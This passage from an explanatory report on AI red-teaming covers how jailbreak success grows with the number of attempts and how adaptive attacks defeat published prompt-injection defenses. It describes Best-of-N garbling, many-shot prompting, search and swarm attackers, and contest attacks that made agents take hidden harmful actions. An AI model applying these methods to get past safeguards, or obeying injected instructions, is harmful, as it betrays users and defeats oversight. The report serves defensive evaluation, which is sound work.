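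Later changes can also undo a fix. In another post, Stone (2022) traced a "zombie" flaw in Apple's Safari browser. Apple fixed it in 2013, a later change brought it back in 2016, and in 2022 attackers were found to be using it. A test that replayed the 2013 attack on every new version might have caught the flaw's return.

In other cases the fix exists but doesn't reach the user. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, described flaws in the Mali graphics processor, which many Android phones use. The supplier had fixed them, but phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and others had not yet received the fixes. Anyone who read the supplier's changes could have learned about flaws that were still exploitable on those phones. Beer also attributes the high share of variants to attackers choosing whatever takes the least effort. If a patch blocks only one route to a mistake in the code, finding another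 route is often less work than finding another mistake.

### Removing the cause

Some fixes rule out a whole kind of mistake. OpenBSD and Firefox are written mostly in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. In a *buffer overflow*, for example, a program writes past the end of the space it has set aside, which may let an attacker run their own code. About half of the twenty most common categories of Firefox flaws that Shi and colleagues list are clearly memory errors. Developers had been fixing these errors one at a time for years and were still making new ones.

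Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these errors by design. Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in these languages and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Google reported that the share had dropped below 20% and estimated that its Rust code had over a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code.

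The OpenBSD study suggests why this worked even though so much of the old code stayed. Repairs gradually reduce the flaws in old code, but new code normally adds more. Once Google's new code no longer added many memory errors, repairs to the old code could make a lasting difference, so finding and fixing bugs was still part of the solution. The change did not remove every kind of flaw. A Rust program can still lack a check on whether a user has permission to open a file.

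In *Playing whack-a-mole is losing* (August 2026), David Adrian, who writes about security engineering, makes a more general case against fixing bugs one by one. Adrian describes two kinds of security people. For the first, security is an identity built on being clever enough to find what others have missed, while the second mainly want to build systems that keep working correctly, including under attack. Adrian worries that careers, conferences and communities reward surprising discoveries, so the first group may overlook solutions that don't involve finding and patching impressive bugs.

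Adrian's main example is the bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. He thinks companies should have bounties because they give outsiders somewhere to report flaws, and outsiders aren't limited by what the company's staff believe about the product. But he says a bounty can't list every bug, and outside reports are arguably the worst way to decide what to fix first, because they interrupt the teams who have to do the work. He thinks a company should instead ask what kinds of bugs keep appearing, where and why, and then make them impossible or harmless. It can also use the bounty as an experiment, by raising the reward for one kind of bug to see whether it is as rare as the security team believes.

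Adrian presents no new data, but his argument fits the record fairly well. The Project Zero figures show what can happen when makers fix only the reported bug and leave similar ones in place, and the Android figures show how much a company can gain by asking why the same kind of flaw keeps coming back. His argument doesn't much help a company that can't afford to rewrite millions of lines of old code and so still has to patch them.

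Bounties could also help measure the effort needed to find a vulnerability. Before the OpenBSD study, Schechter had proposed a market for trading reports of new vulnerabilities, where the price would roughly reflect that effort. If a company has to keep raising its reward to get the same number of reports, its product is probably getting harder to break. An AI developer could track the reward needed to attract jailbreak reports in the same way.

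### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A software patch usually changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the program as it was. Engineers can read the change, work out which inputs it affects and run the old tests again. This doesn't always prevent mistakes, as the Safari flaw shows, but when a repair fails, someone can usually find out where and when. Stone could date that flaw's return to 2016 because the code has a revision history.

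Unlike patching software, training a language model to refuse an attack adjusts a very large number of internal values, called weights, which the model also uses for everything else. No single line contains the weakness, so nobody can read the change and confirm that the weakness is gone. If the museum trains its chatbot to refuse bedtime stories about the treasure hunt, the chatbot may also start to refuse ordinary bedtime stories, or become easier to fool in some unrelated way. The developer can only find out by testing. Training may also do more good than a software patch would, if the chatbot learns to protect the answers however a visitor asks for them.

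A language model may not improve with age as OpenBSD did. OpenBSD's clearest gains were in code that stayed almost the same for seven and a half years while people removed its flaws. A language model has no equivalent of that stable code, because each round of training can alter behavior that testers have already checked. When a developer replaces the model with a new one, the earlier test results may no longer apply.

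Unlike many software makers, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, so attackers can't exploit people who are slow to install the fix. In Rescorla's terms, C_pub may be close to zero, which makes it much easier to justify finding and fixing flaws. This doesn't help with downloaded models, because the developer can't make people install a new version.

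The comparison works better for the software around a model. The email assistant that passes on a scammer's link is partly a language model and partly an ordinary program that decides which messages the model reads and what it may do with them. Engineers can inspect and test that program like any other. If they change it so that summaries never contain live links, they can check the change by reading the code, regardless of what the model has learned.

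## How does attack success grow with the number of attempts?

A developer who tests a repaired model by attacking it must decide how many attempts to make. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on a later try.

### Ten thousand attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack based on repeated random attempts. A program takes a forbidden request, shuffles some letters, capitalizes others at random and sends the result to the model. If the model refuses, the program makes new random changes to the original request and tries again, until the model complies or the program has made N attempts. Unlike an attacker who reads each reply and adjusts the next message, the program doesn't use the model's replies to choose its changes.

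The team used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. When they sent each request once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of them (0.6%). With up to 100 garbled versions of each request, the attack success rate (ASR) was 41%, and with up to 10,000 it was 78%. GPT-4o's ASR reached 89% with up to 10,000 versions. The first 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost about $9 and succeeded for half of the requests.

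On GPT-4o, 500 garbled attempts succeeded on 56% of the requests, 22 times as many as 500 plain repetitions did. But the successful garbled prompts were unreliable, working again only about 20% of the time when resent.

Both models are long out of date, and later work has mostly taken up the shape of the curve. After k attempts per request,

−log ASR ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model. This is a power law. When the ASR is high, −log ASR is almost the same as the share of requests still unbroken (0.105 against 0.1 at an ASR of 90%). Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore cuts the unbroken share by about the same factor. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 text attempts, it predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although it came out too low for the models that were easiest to break.

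### Where the power law comes from

A power law is surprising here. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each request on its own does follow the exponential rule. The power law appears only in the average over requests, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, much as IBM's bugs together followed c/t.

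Averaging doesn't always produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). For b below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so many requests are very hard to break. These requests form the *heavy tail* that produces the power law. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail. The attack broke every request within the budget, and the unbroken share fell faster than any power law.

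A worked example needs a distribution for p, and the usual choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1−p)^(β−1). When α is small and β is large, most requests have a p very close to zero, and a few have a much higher one. The average p is α/(α + β).

Now condition on k failures. This multiplies the density by (1 − p)^k, which has the same effect as adding k to β. So a request that has survived k attempts breaks on the next one with an average chance of α/(α + β + k). When α is small compared with β, this is about α/(β + k). If S(k) is the share of requests still unbroken, then

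d(log S)/dk ≈ −α/(β + k)

and integrating from zero gives

S(k) ≈ (β/(β + k))^α

Once k is much larger than β, this is close to β^α · k^(−α), a power law with exponent α.

With α = 0.3 and β = 30, the ASR is about 1% at one attempt, 36% at 100 and 82.5% at 10,000. If every attempt on a request has failed, the next has a 0.23% chance of success after 100 attempts and a 0.003% chance after 10,000. In the later part of the curve, every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of requests that remain unbroken, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

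### Two repairs with the same test score

Suppose the developer trains this model against the attack, and this roughly halves p for every request, raising β from 30 to 60. Because S depends only on the ratio of k to β, the attacker can regain the old success rate by making twice as many attempts. An ASR of 36% now takes 200 attempts instead of 100.

A different repair might make half of the requests impossible to answer and leave the others unaffected. For example, the developer might remove the information needed to answer that half from the system.

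| Attempts per request | ASR before | Every p halved | Half of the requests impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 35.6% | 25.5% | 17.8% |
| 1,000 | 65.4% | 57.7% | 32.7% |
| 10,000 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 41.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 95.6% | 94.6% | 47.8% |

A test with few attempts per request can't distinguish these two repairs. If testers make ten attempts at each of 159 requests, they should expect about seven successes after either repair. If they make 10,000 attempts at each, they should expect about 125 successes after the first repair and 66 after the second.

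The first repair still helps against an attacker limited to ten attempts, nearly halving the attack success rate. But an attacker who can leave a program running overnight can easily make twice as many attempts.

A better attack method can also cancel the developer's gain. Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with sample conversations in which an assistant complies. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combination reached an ASR of 74% after 274 attempts, while the original attack needed 6,000. The developer would have to halve every p more than four times to offset this.

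### Forecasting a large attack from a small test

Few developers can run 10,000 attempts at every request on every version of a model, so they would like to predict the result from 100. Extrapolating from each request's observed success rate goes wrong for requests that never broke in the test, because it sets their p to exactly zero. By the rule of three, 100 failed attempts show only that p is probably below 3%. In the worked example, 64% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, and almost half of those break by the thousandth.

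Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a Beta distribution to all the requests together. Their method, SABER, then starts from the ASR measured after n attempts and extends the power law to N attempts:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method. For example, when garbled text was used against GPT-4.1-mini, SABER predicted 89% and the obvious method predicted 77%, while the true rate was 93%.

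They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that used a specially trained model to write additions to the prompt did better than garbling on a single attempt. Garbling had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack. A developer who tests with one attempt per request may therefore prioritize defending against the attack that is less dangerous over many attempts.

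SABER assumes a roughly Beta distribution, which doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack combining several techniques that succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests, rarely for a long tail of others, and never in 100 attempts for many. A single Beta distribution could not represent this, so the study added a separate group of requests with p equal to zero. That may well fit better, but 100 attempts can't show whether the attack would never succeed on a request in that group or would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The forecast for a large attack depends almost entirely on that difference.

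Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, goes further and argues that the exponent is not fixed. The paper uses a model from the physics of glass, in which each request sits behind a barrier and each variation of the prompt gives the attacker a different chance of getting over it. If barrier heights follow a bell curve, very hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts. In experiments on small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Extending a straight line from the early part of such a curve therefore underestimates how often attacks succeed after many attempts.

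When Biroli extrapolated from 100 variations of each prompt to 10,000, the new model's predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. SABER's formula was off by factors of 1.7 and almost 2. However, Biroli's fit used more replies than the attack it was predicting, with 300 for each of the 100 variations. Most of the experiments also added random noise to the attacked model's internal representation of the prompt, which someone who can only send messages could not do.

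In Biroli's model, if two AI systems have the same average barrier, the one whose requests vary more in difficulty is weaker against a few attempts but stronger against very many, which agrees with the table above. It has some low barriers that are quickly overcome and a few extremely high ones that still block attacks after many attempts.

### Faster curves and curves that level off

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the type of attack can change the law itself. They sampled many replies to harmful requests, with and without a string of near-gibberish that an algorithm had designed to weaken the model's refusals. Without the string, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power law. With it, the share could fall as

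C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

which starts out like a power law and later becomes exponential. In their explanation, a strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of breaking, and μ grows with that minimum. The curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, bent clearly away from a power law under attack. For a stronger model, which they label GPT-Turbo-4.5, it stayed approximately straight.

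The change would be easy to miss in a small test. Suppose an attack on the model in the worked example adds an independent 0.1% chance of success to every attempt. After 100 attempts, the ASR is 42% instead of 36%, a difference that could easily be noise. After 10,000 attempts, it is nearly 100% instead of 82.5%.

Biroli suspects that the bend comes from the test set. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once the attack has very probably broken all the others, the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for that one request. When Biroli used more requests, the bend moved to larger numbers of attempts, as this explanation predicts. This doesn't quite show that the same explanation holds for Halder and colleagues' attack, which used a different method. Comparing results with and without the string won't show it either, because a stronger attack should make the bend appear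 after fewer attempts under either explanation. Repeating their experiment with a much longer list of requests would be a better check.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, counted computing operations instead of attempts so that they could compare four different types of attack. They modeled success as a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. With the same computing power, attacks that rewrite the prompt in ordinary language were generally more successful than attacks that optimize it mathematically. Models were typically easier to jailbreak with requests for misinformation than with requests for other kinds of harm.

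If success really levels off, a developer can stop testing once the curve is flat, because a hundred times as many attempts with the same attack would gain little. Under a power law, stopping there would be a mistake. In the worked example, the ASR rises by only about half a percentage point between 9,000 and 10,000 attempts, which looks like a ceiling on an ordinary graph, but it reaches 96% by a million. A true ceiling below 100% requires some requests that the attack can never break, like those in the last column of the table. Even a true ceiling applies to only one type of attack, so it is of little use in predicting how often another type would succeed.

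Wang and colleagues' curve doesn't directly contradict the power law, because they measured effort and success differently. The shape of the curve probably depends on the attack, the model and the list of requests, so a developer shouldn't rely on a forecast far beyond the largest budget tested.

### How much of the growth is real?

More attempts also give the automated judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never complies with anything harmful, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. The judge will record a false success on about 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each, and on nearly all of them after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by checking every flagged reply by hand.

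*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example of how much the measured success rate depends on how answers are checked. Repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal review by hand. So repetition does seem to get real harmful answers out of a model, but fewer than half as many as the crudest check suggests. The study leaves open how much of the remaining growth comes from incoherent replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

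In Biroli's experiments, one judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe and another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. People who read a sample of one model's replies without seeing the labels agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Biroli's curve fitted the results under either judge, which supports its general shape, but the estimate of how hard the model is to break depended on the judge.

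A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks, including Best-of-N, against five models and collected ten verdicts from the judge on each success. The ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they counted only the attacks judged harmful in all ten verdicts. This fall disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so it came entirely from the judge. With a different random seed, most results moved by up to 20 points, and one type moved by 50. These figures come from a test with only ten requests, so each request is worth ten points.

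Requiring ten harmful verdicts is a sensible way to filter out verdicts that a judge reaches by chance. It makes less sense to count an attack only if it works ten times out of ten, because someone who wants one dangerous answer, and can recognize it, can still get it after nine refusals.

This noise is a serious problem for a developer with a small budget. Even with a perfect judge, an ASR of 36% measured on 159 requests has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. If a new version scores eight points lower, the model may have improved, or the drop may be due to chance. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks was more stable than the absolute figures and generally stayed the same when they varied the seed and the judging. But Feng and colleagues' results show that the ranking can change with the number of attempts.

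Results also depend on how the testers configure an attack. Many attacks have settings, such as the number of sample conversations or the prompt template, and published tests often report only one combination of them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) recommends that researchers report how much the ASR varies across settings and the combined coverage of all the variants. Combined coverage is closer to what a real attacker can achieve, since someone with 1,000 attempts can spread them across several settings.

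### Do a few people find most of the attacks?

Everything so far concerns programs that repeat the same kind of attempt. Whether success is also very unequal among human attackers is a separate question. The power law in the number of attempts comes from differences between requests, so it could appear even if every attacker were equally skilled. A few experts could also dominate a contest even if every request were equally hard.

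*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. At least some attacks worked on every model. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in total, or about 19 times each on average.

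The paper mentions a "Pareto distribution of contributions" and warns that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. A Pareto distribution is a power law, but the discussion of the results gives neither an exponent nor the top participants' share of successes, so "Pareto" may just mean "very unequal".

To identify the most reusable attacks, Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five groups, four of which each came from a single person. The largest contained 63 successful attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The participant behind it had more than three times as many successes with this one template as the average participant had in the whole contest. For two of the models, the count of successful attacks began rising sharply at about the time people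 found such templates.

Over the whole contest, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of the slowdown expected from a power law. The two patterns are compatible because Best-of-N stops attempting a request once it succeeds, leaving only the harder requests, while contestants could break the same scenario many times with slightly different text and reuse whatever had worked before.

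*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier, larger contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. Over 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. Yet attacks from the contest came close to a 100% success rate within ten queries on most models. The best attacks were evidently far better than the average attempt, so the average success rate is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

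The spread looked different again in a smaller contest with a fixed list of 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) reports that 504 people registered, only 217 were active, and the majority never solved anything. But over half of the active participants solved at least ten challenges, and a third solved all 11. That third made up about 14% of registrants, and the figures imply that they produced between 35% and 63% of all solutions. This looks more like a split between people who could solve the challenges and people who couldn't (or didn't try) than like a power law. The limit of 11 challenges also prevented the best participants from pulling far ahead of the good ones.

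Nobody seems to have fitted a power law to success among the participants in these contests. To do it properly, the organizers would have to count each person's attempts as well as successes, because someone who tries ten times as often will usually succeed more often even if they are no more skilled. They would also have to decide whether 63 copies of one template count as 63 discoveries or as one.

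## What changes when the attacker adapts, or is more capable than the red team?

The garbled-text program in the Best-of-N experiments relied on repetition. An attacker who learns from the model's replies may need far fewer attempts.

### Searching for a weakness

An attacker can deliberately search for a weakness that ordinary users would find only by chance. If some failed attempts come closer to succeeding than others, the attacker can keep the changes that helped, drop the rest and try again. This kind of search creates *optimization pressure*, a push toward failure.

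Suppose the museum chatbot reveals the treasure-hunt answers only when a message gets 20 details right, each with two options, such as verse or prose, or polite or rude. A message with random details has about a one-in-a-million chance of working. An attacker who learns only whether each message worked has to try one combination after another, which takes about half a million attempts on average. But if the refusals get a little friendlier with each correct detail, the attacker can change one detail at a time and keep the changes that help, which takes at most 21 messages.

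Now the developer trains the chatbot so that five more details have to be right.

| | 20 details | 25 details |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random message works | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 34 million |
| Average attempts if replies show only success or failure | 524,000 | 16.8 million |
| Most attempts needed if replies show how many details are right | 21 | 26 |
| Chance that the best possible message works | 100% | 100% |

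The average failure rate has fallen by a factor of 32, but the worst case hasn't changed, and an attacker who can read the refusals needs only five more messages. The developer would have done better to make every refusal identical, so that the attacker needed half a million attempts instead of 21. In real systems, changing one detail can alter the effect of another, so searches take longer than in this example and sometimes get stuck.

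### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers learned about this problem from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An *adversarial example* is a picture changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but the classifier mislabels it. An attacker with full access to the classifier can compute its *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. The attacker can use the gradient, like the friendlier refusals, to find which changes help.

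*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to the standard attack, for example by randomly scrambling the picture before the classifier saw it. The classifier still made the same kinds of mistake, but the attack could no longer find them. Athalye and his colleagues averaged over the randomness, or replaced the step that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defenses used adversarial training, and the better one still labeled 47% of the attacked pictures correctly, while several of the broken defenses fell to 0%.

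They also listed warning signs that a defense has only made failures harder for the attack to find. One is that random guessing finds failures that the supposedly stronger attack missed. A red team that tests chatbots could run the same check with little effort.

By 2020, nearly all new image defenses came with a test against an adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defenses and defeated all of them. The original tests had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones that had failed, and needed only well-known tools. All but one of the teams behind the defenses replied, and every team that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

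Image defenses still lag behind attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that none combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to work on large models. Adversarial training remains robust in tests, but it makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did something similar for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They examined twelve defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had generally used either a fixed set of attacks or a general-purpose attack not adapted to the defense.

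The team used four families of attack and chose whichever seemed most likely to work on each defense:

- Gradient attacks adapt the method from image classifiers to text. They were the least reliable, and the team used them on only one defense.
- In reinforcement learning, a model writes an attack, sees a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then rewards it for the approaches that scored best.
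- In search, one language model rewrites promising attacks, another scores the results from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied set of the best ones.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
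| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for AI agents. The search attack reached 96% in the same setting. Anyone comparing defenses by their published scores would have thought this one had nearly solved the problem.

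MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarizing task. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from something it read and not from the user. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. Given a description of the defense, it generated injections that made the model behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but most attacks succeeded anyway.

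As a group, people did better than the search program. Both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The program succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded on each. This comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the program ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

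### Are these attackers realistic?

A developer might object that no real attacker has an unlimited budget and such detailed feedback. Nasr and colleagues openly assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take.

The search attack needed fairly few queries, though. It stopped after 800 queries to the target, and usually made little progress after the first 100 or 200. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defense. Someone could send that many messages in an afternoon, so the objection about budgets doesn't explain much of the gap between 2% and 96%.

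Some systems held up better. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs in parallel would raise these figures. They also conclude that prompt-based defenses add no robustness. That fits the other models they tested, but Spotlighting does seem to have helped GPT-5 Mini, without impairing its performance on ordinary tasks. PIGuard, by contrast, reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

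The objection about feedback is more convincing. The search program received the target's output and, when the target was a filter, the filter's confidence score for having caught an attack. Contestants could watch the model's reasoning and actions as they happened. Someone who hides an instruction in an email to a stranger normally sees none of this. In the treasure-hunt example, the search takes 21 attempts with feedback and half a million without it. But attackers can often sign up for the same assistant, practice on their own account, and send the email only once the attack works there. The attack must then also work in the stranger's account, which has different emails and settings.

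In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) asked the attacked model to explain why each attack had failed, and gave the explanation to a separate attacker as feedback. The next attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points more often when the explanation could draw on the model's earlier reasoning. Hiding that reasoning therefore makes attacks less successful, but doesn't stop them.

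The other experiment, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), retested several of the same defenses on small models. The attacker could see whether each injection had worked and revise it, but had no access to the model's internals. On one model, the average success rate of the strongest attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Success rates reached up to 50% against some defenses, including some that had looked best against fixed attacks, such as MetaSecAlign. The increase was much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, but the models and attacks also differed. Fixed attacks seem to make defenses look better than they are, by an amount that depends heavily on the attacker.

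Success per attempt was also low in the human contest, where only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. A casual attacker would probably have given up. But these rates are hard to interpret because the contest rewarded the shortest working attack, which encouraged people to keep submitting trimmed versions of attacks that already worked. This may be why success per submission was sometimes higher with a defense than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 28.8% with no defense and 43.7% with Spotlighting.

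*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that disagreements about whether a defense works are often disagreements about which attacker to assume. People in this field usually assume that attackers control some of what the model reads, know which defenses are in place and can keep refining their attacks, but can't alter the model itself. A developer can reasonably claim to stop only weaker attackers than this, as long as the developer specifies which ones.

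Adaptive attackers don't always succeed. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine systems with different defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check written in ordinary code inspected each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

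### When the target outgrows the red team

Attackers may also be more capable than the red team, whatever their methods. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Each attacker used methods that imitate human red-teamers and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Before the experiment, they retrained the attacking models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, so that reluctance to attack would not be mistaken for inability.

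More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. For most targets, the ASR followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two scores. If the attacker's score is s and the target's is t, the gap is

δ = log(s/(1 − s)) − log(t/(1 − t))

and the typical curve is

log(ASR/(1 − ASR)) ≈ 1.73 · δ − 0.79

Two equally capable models have a gap of zero, which gives an ASR of about 31%. Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models, treating a person as an attacker who scores 89.8%. The next table gives that forecast for four targets and adds a more capable attacker who arrives later.

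| Target's exam score | ASR of a red team scoring 89.8% | ASR of a later attacker scoring 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 97% |
| 90% | 30% | 89% |
| 95% | 11% | 70% |
| 98% | 2% | 31% |

If a developer kept the same red team through all four models, its attack success rate (ASR) would fall from 64% to 2%. According to the curve, this would happen simply because the targets had become more capable, though the developer might well credit the repairs made along the way. The newer models would be safer from attackers no better than the red team. But a model that scored 95%, and looked fairly safe at an ASR of 11%, would face an ASR of 70% against the stronger attacker, even though the model hadn't changed. This is a particular problem for models that people have already downloaded.

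The figures are rough. Small differences between exam scores near 100% have a large effect on the formula but probably mean little. Exam scores also describe human attackers poorly, because a person can reuse a trick from one request in the next. The curve does have some predictive value, since the version fitted to one family of open models closely matched results on leading closed models not used in the fit.

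Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than the curve predicts from their exam scores, probably because of heavy safety training. The Llama 2 models were also known for refusing harmless requests, so some of this robustness may have made them less useful. Later Llama models fit the curve again. A developer can evidently make a model more robust than its capability predicts, but has to do so again for each new model.

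*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a red team falling behind. It reports that attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. People wrote those attacks for earlier models, so reusing them is closer to a static test than a new contest would be. Still, the low success rate could easily give the impression that prompt injection is nearly solved.

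Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried a stronger attacker. They set up eight pairs of AI agents that shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session.

| Target | ASR of Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | ASR of Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | ASR of Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
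|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

A red team that used Gemini 3.8 Flash would have found no failures in Gemini 4 Argon. With Argon as the attacker and the full number of attempts, attacks succeeded in a third of the scenarios. But the last column also shows progress, because even the strongest attacker did far worse against Argon than against the older models. Feedback also helped the Flash attacker, whose ASR rose from 0% to 8% when it could read Argon's reasoning.

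These results probably don't translate directly into harm. The actions were mostly harmless, and a model that follows an attacker's harmless instruction might still refuse a dangerous one. The team also switched off the protections that Google adds around its models. They chose harmless actions to test whether a model can ignore instructions from the wrong source without relying on its knowledge of what is dangerous, and they point out that several harmless steps can add up to a harmful one.

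### More computing power on both sides

Attackers and defenders can both improve by using more compute. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of each in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mostly used language models that classify text, for example as spam or ordinary email, because it is easy to tell when an attack has fooled a classifier. In each round of adversarial training, they generated new attacks against the current version of the model and trained it on them. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

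They then worked out how much computing power an attacker would need to reach an ASR of 2% on the spam task. The relation was roughly a power law:

attack cost ∝ (training cost)^s

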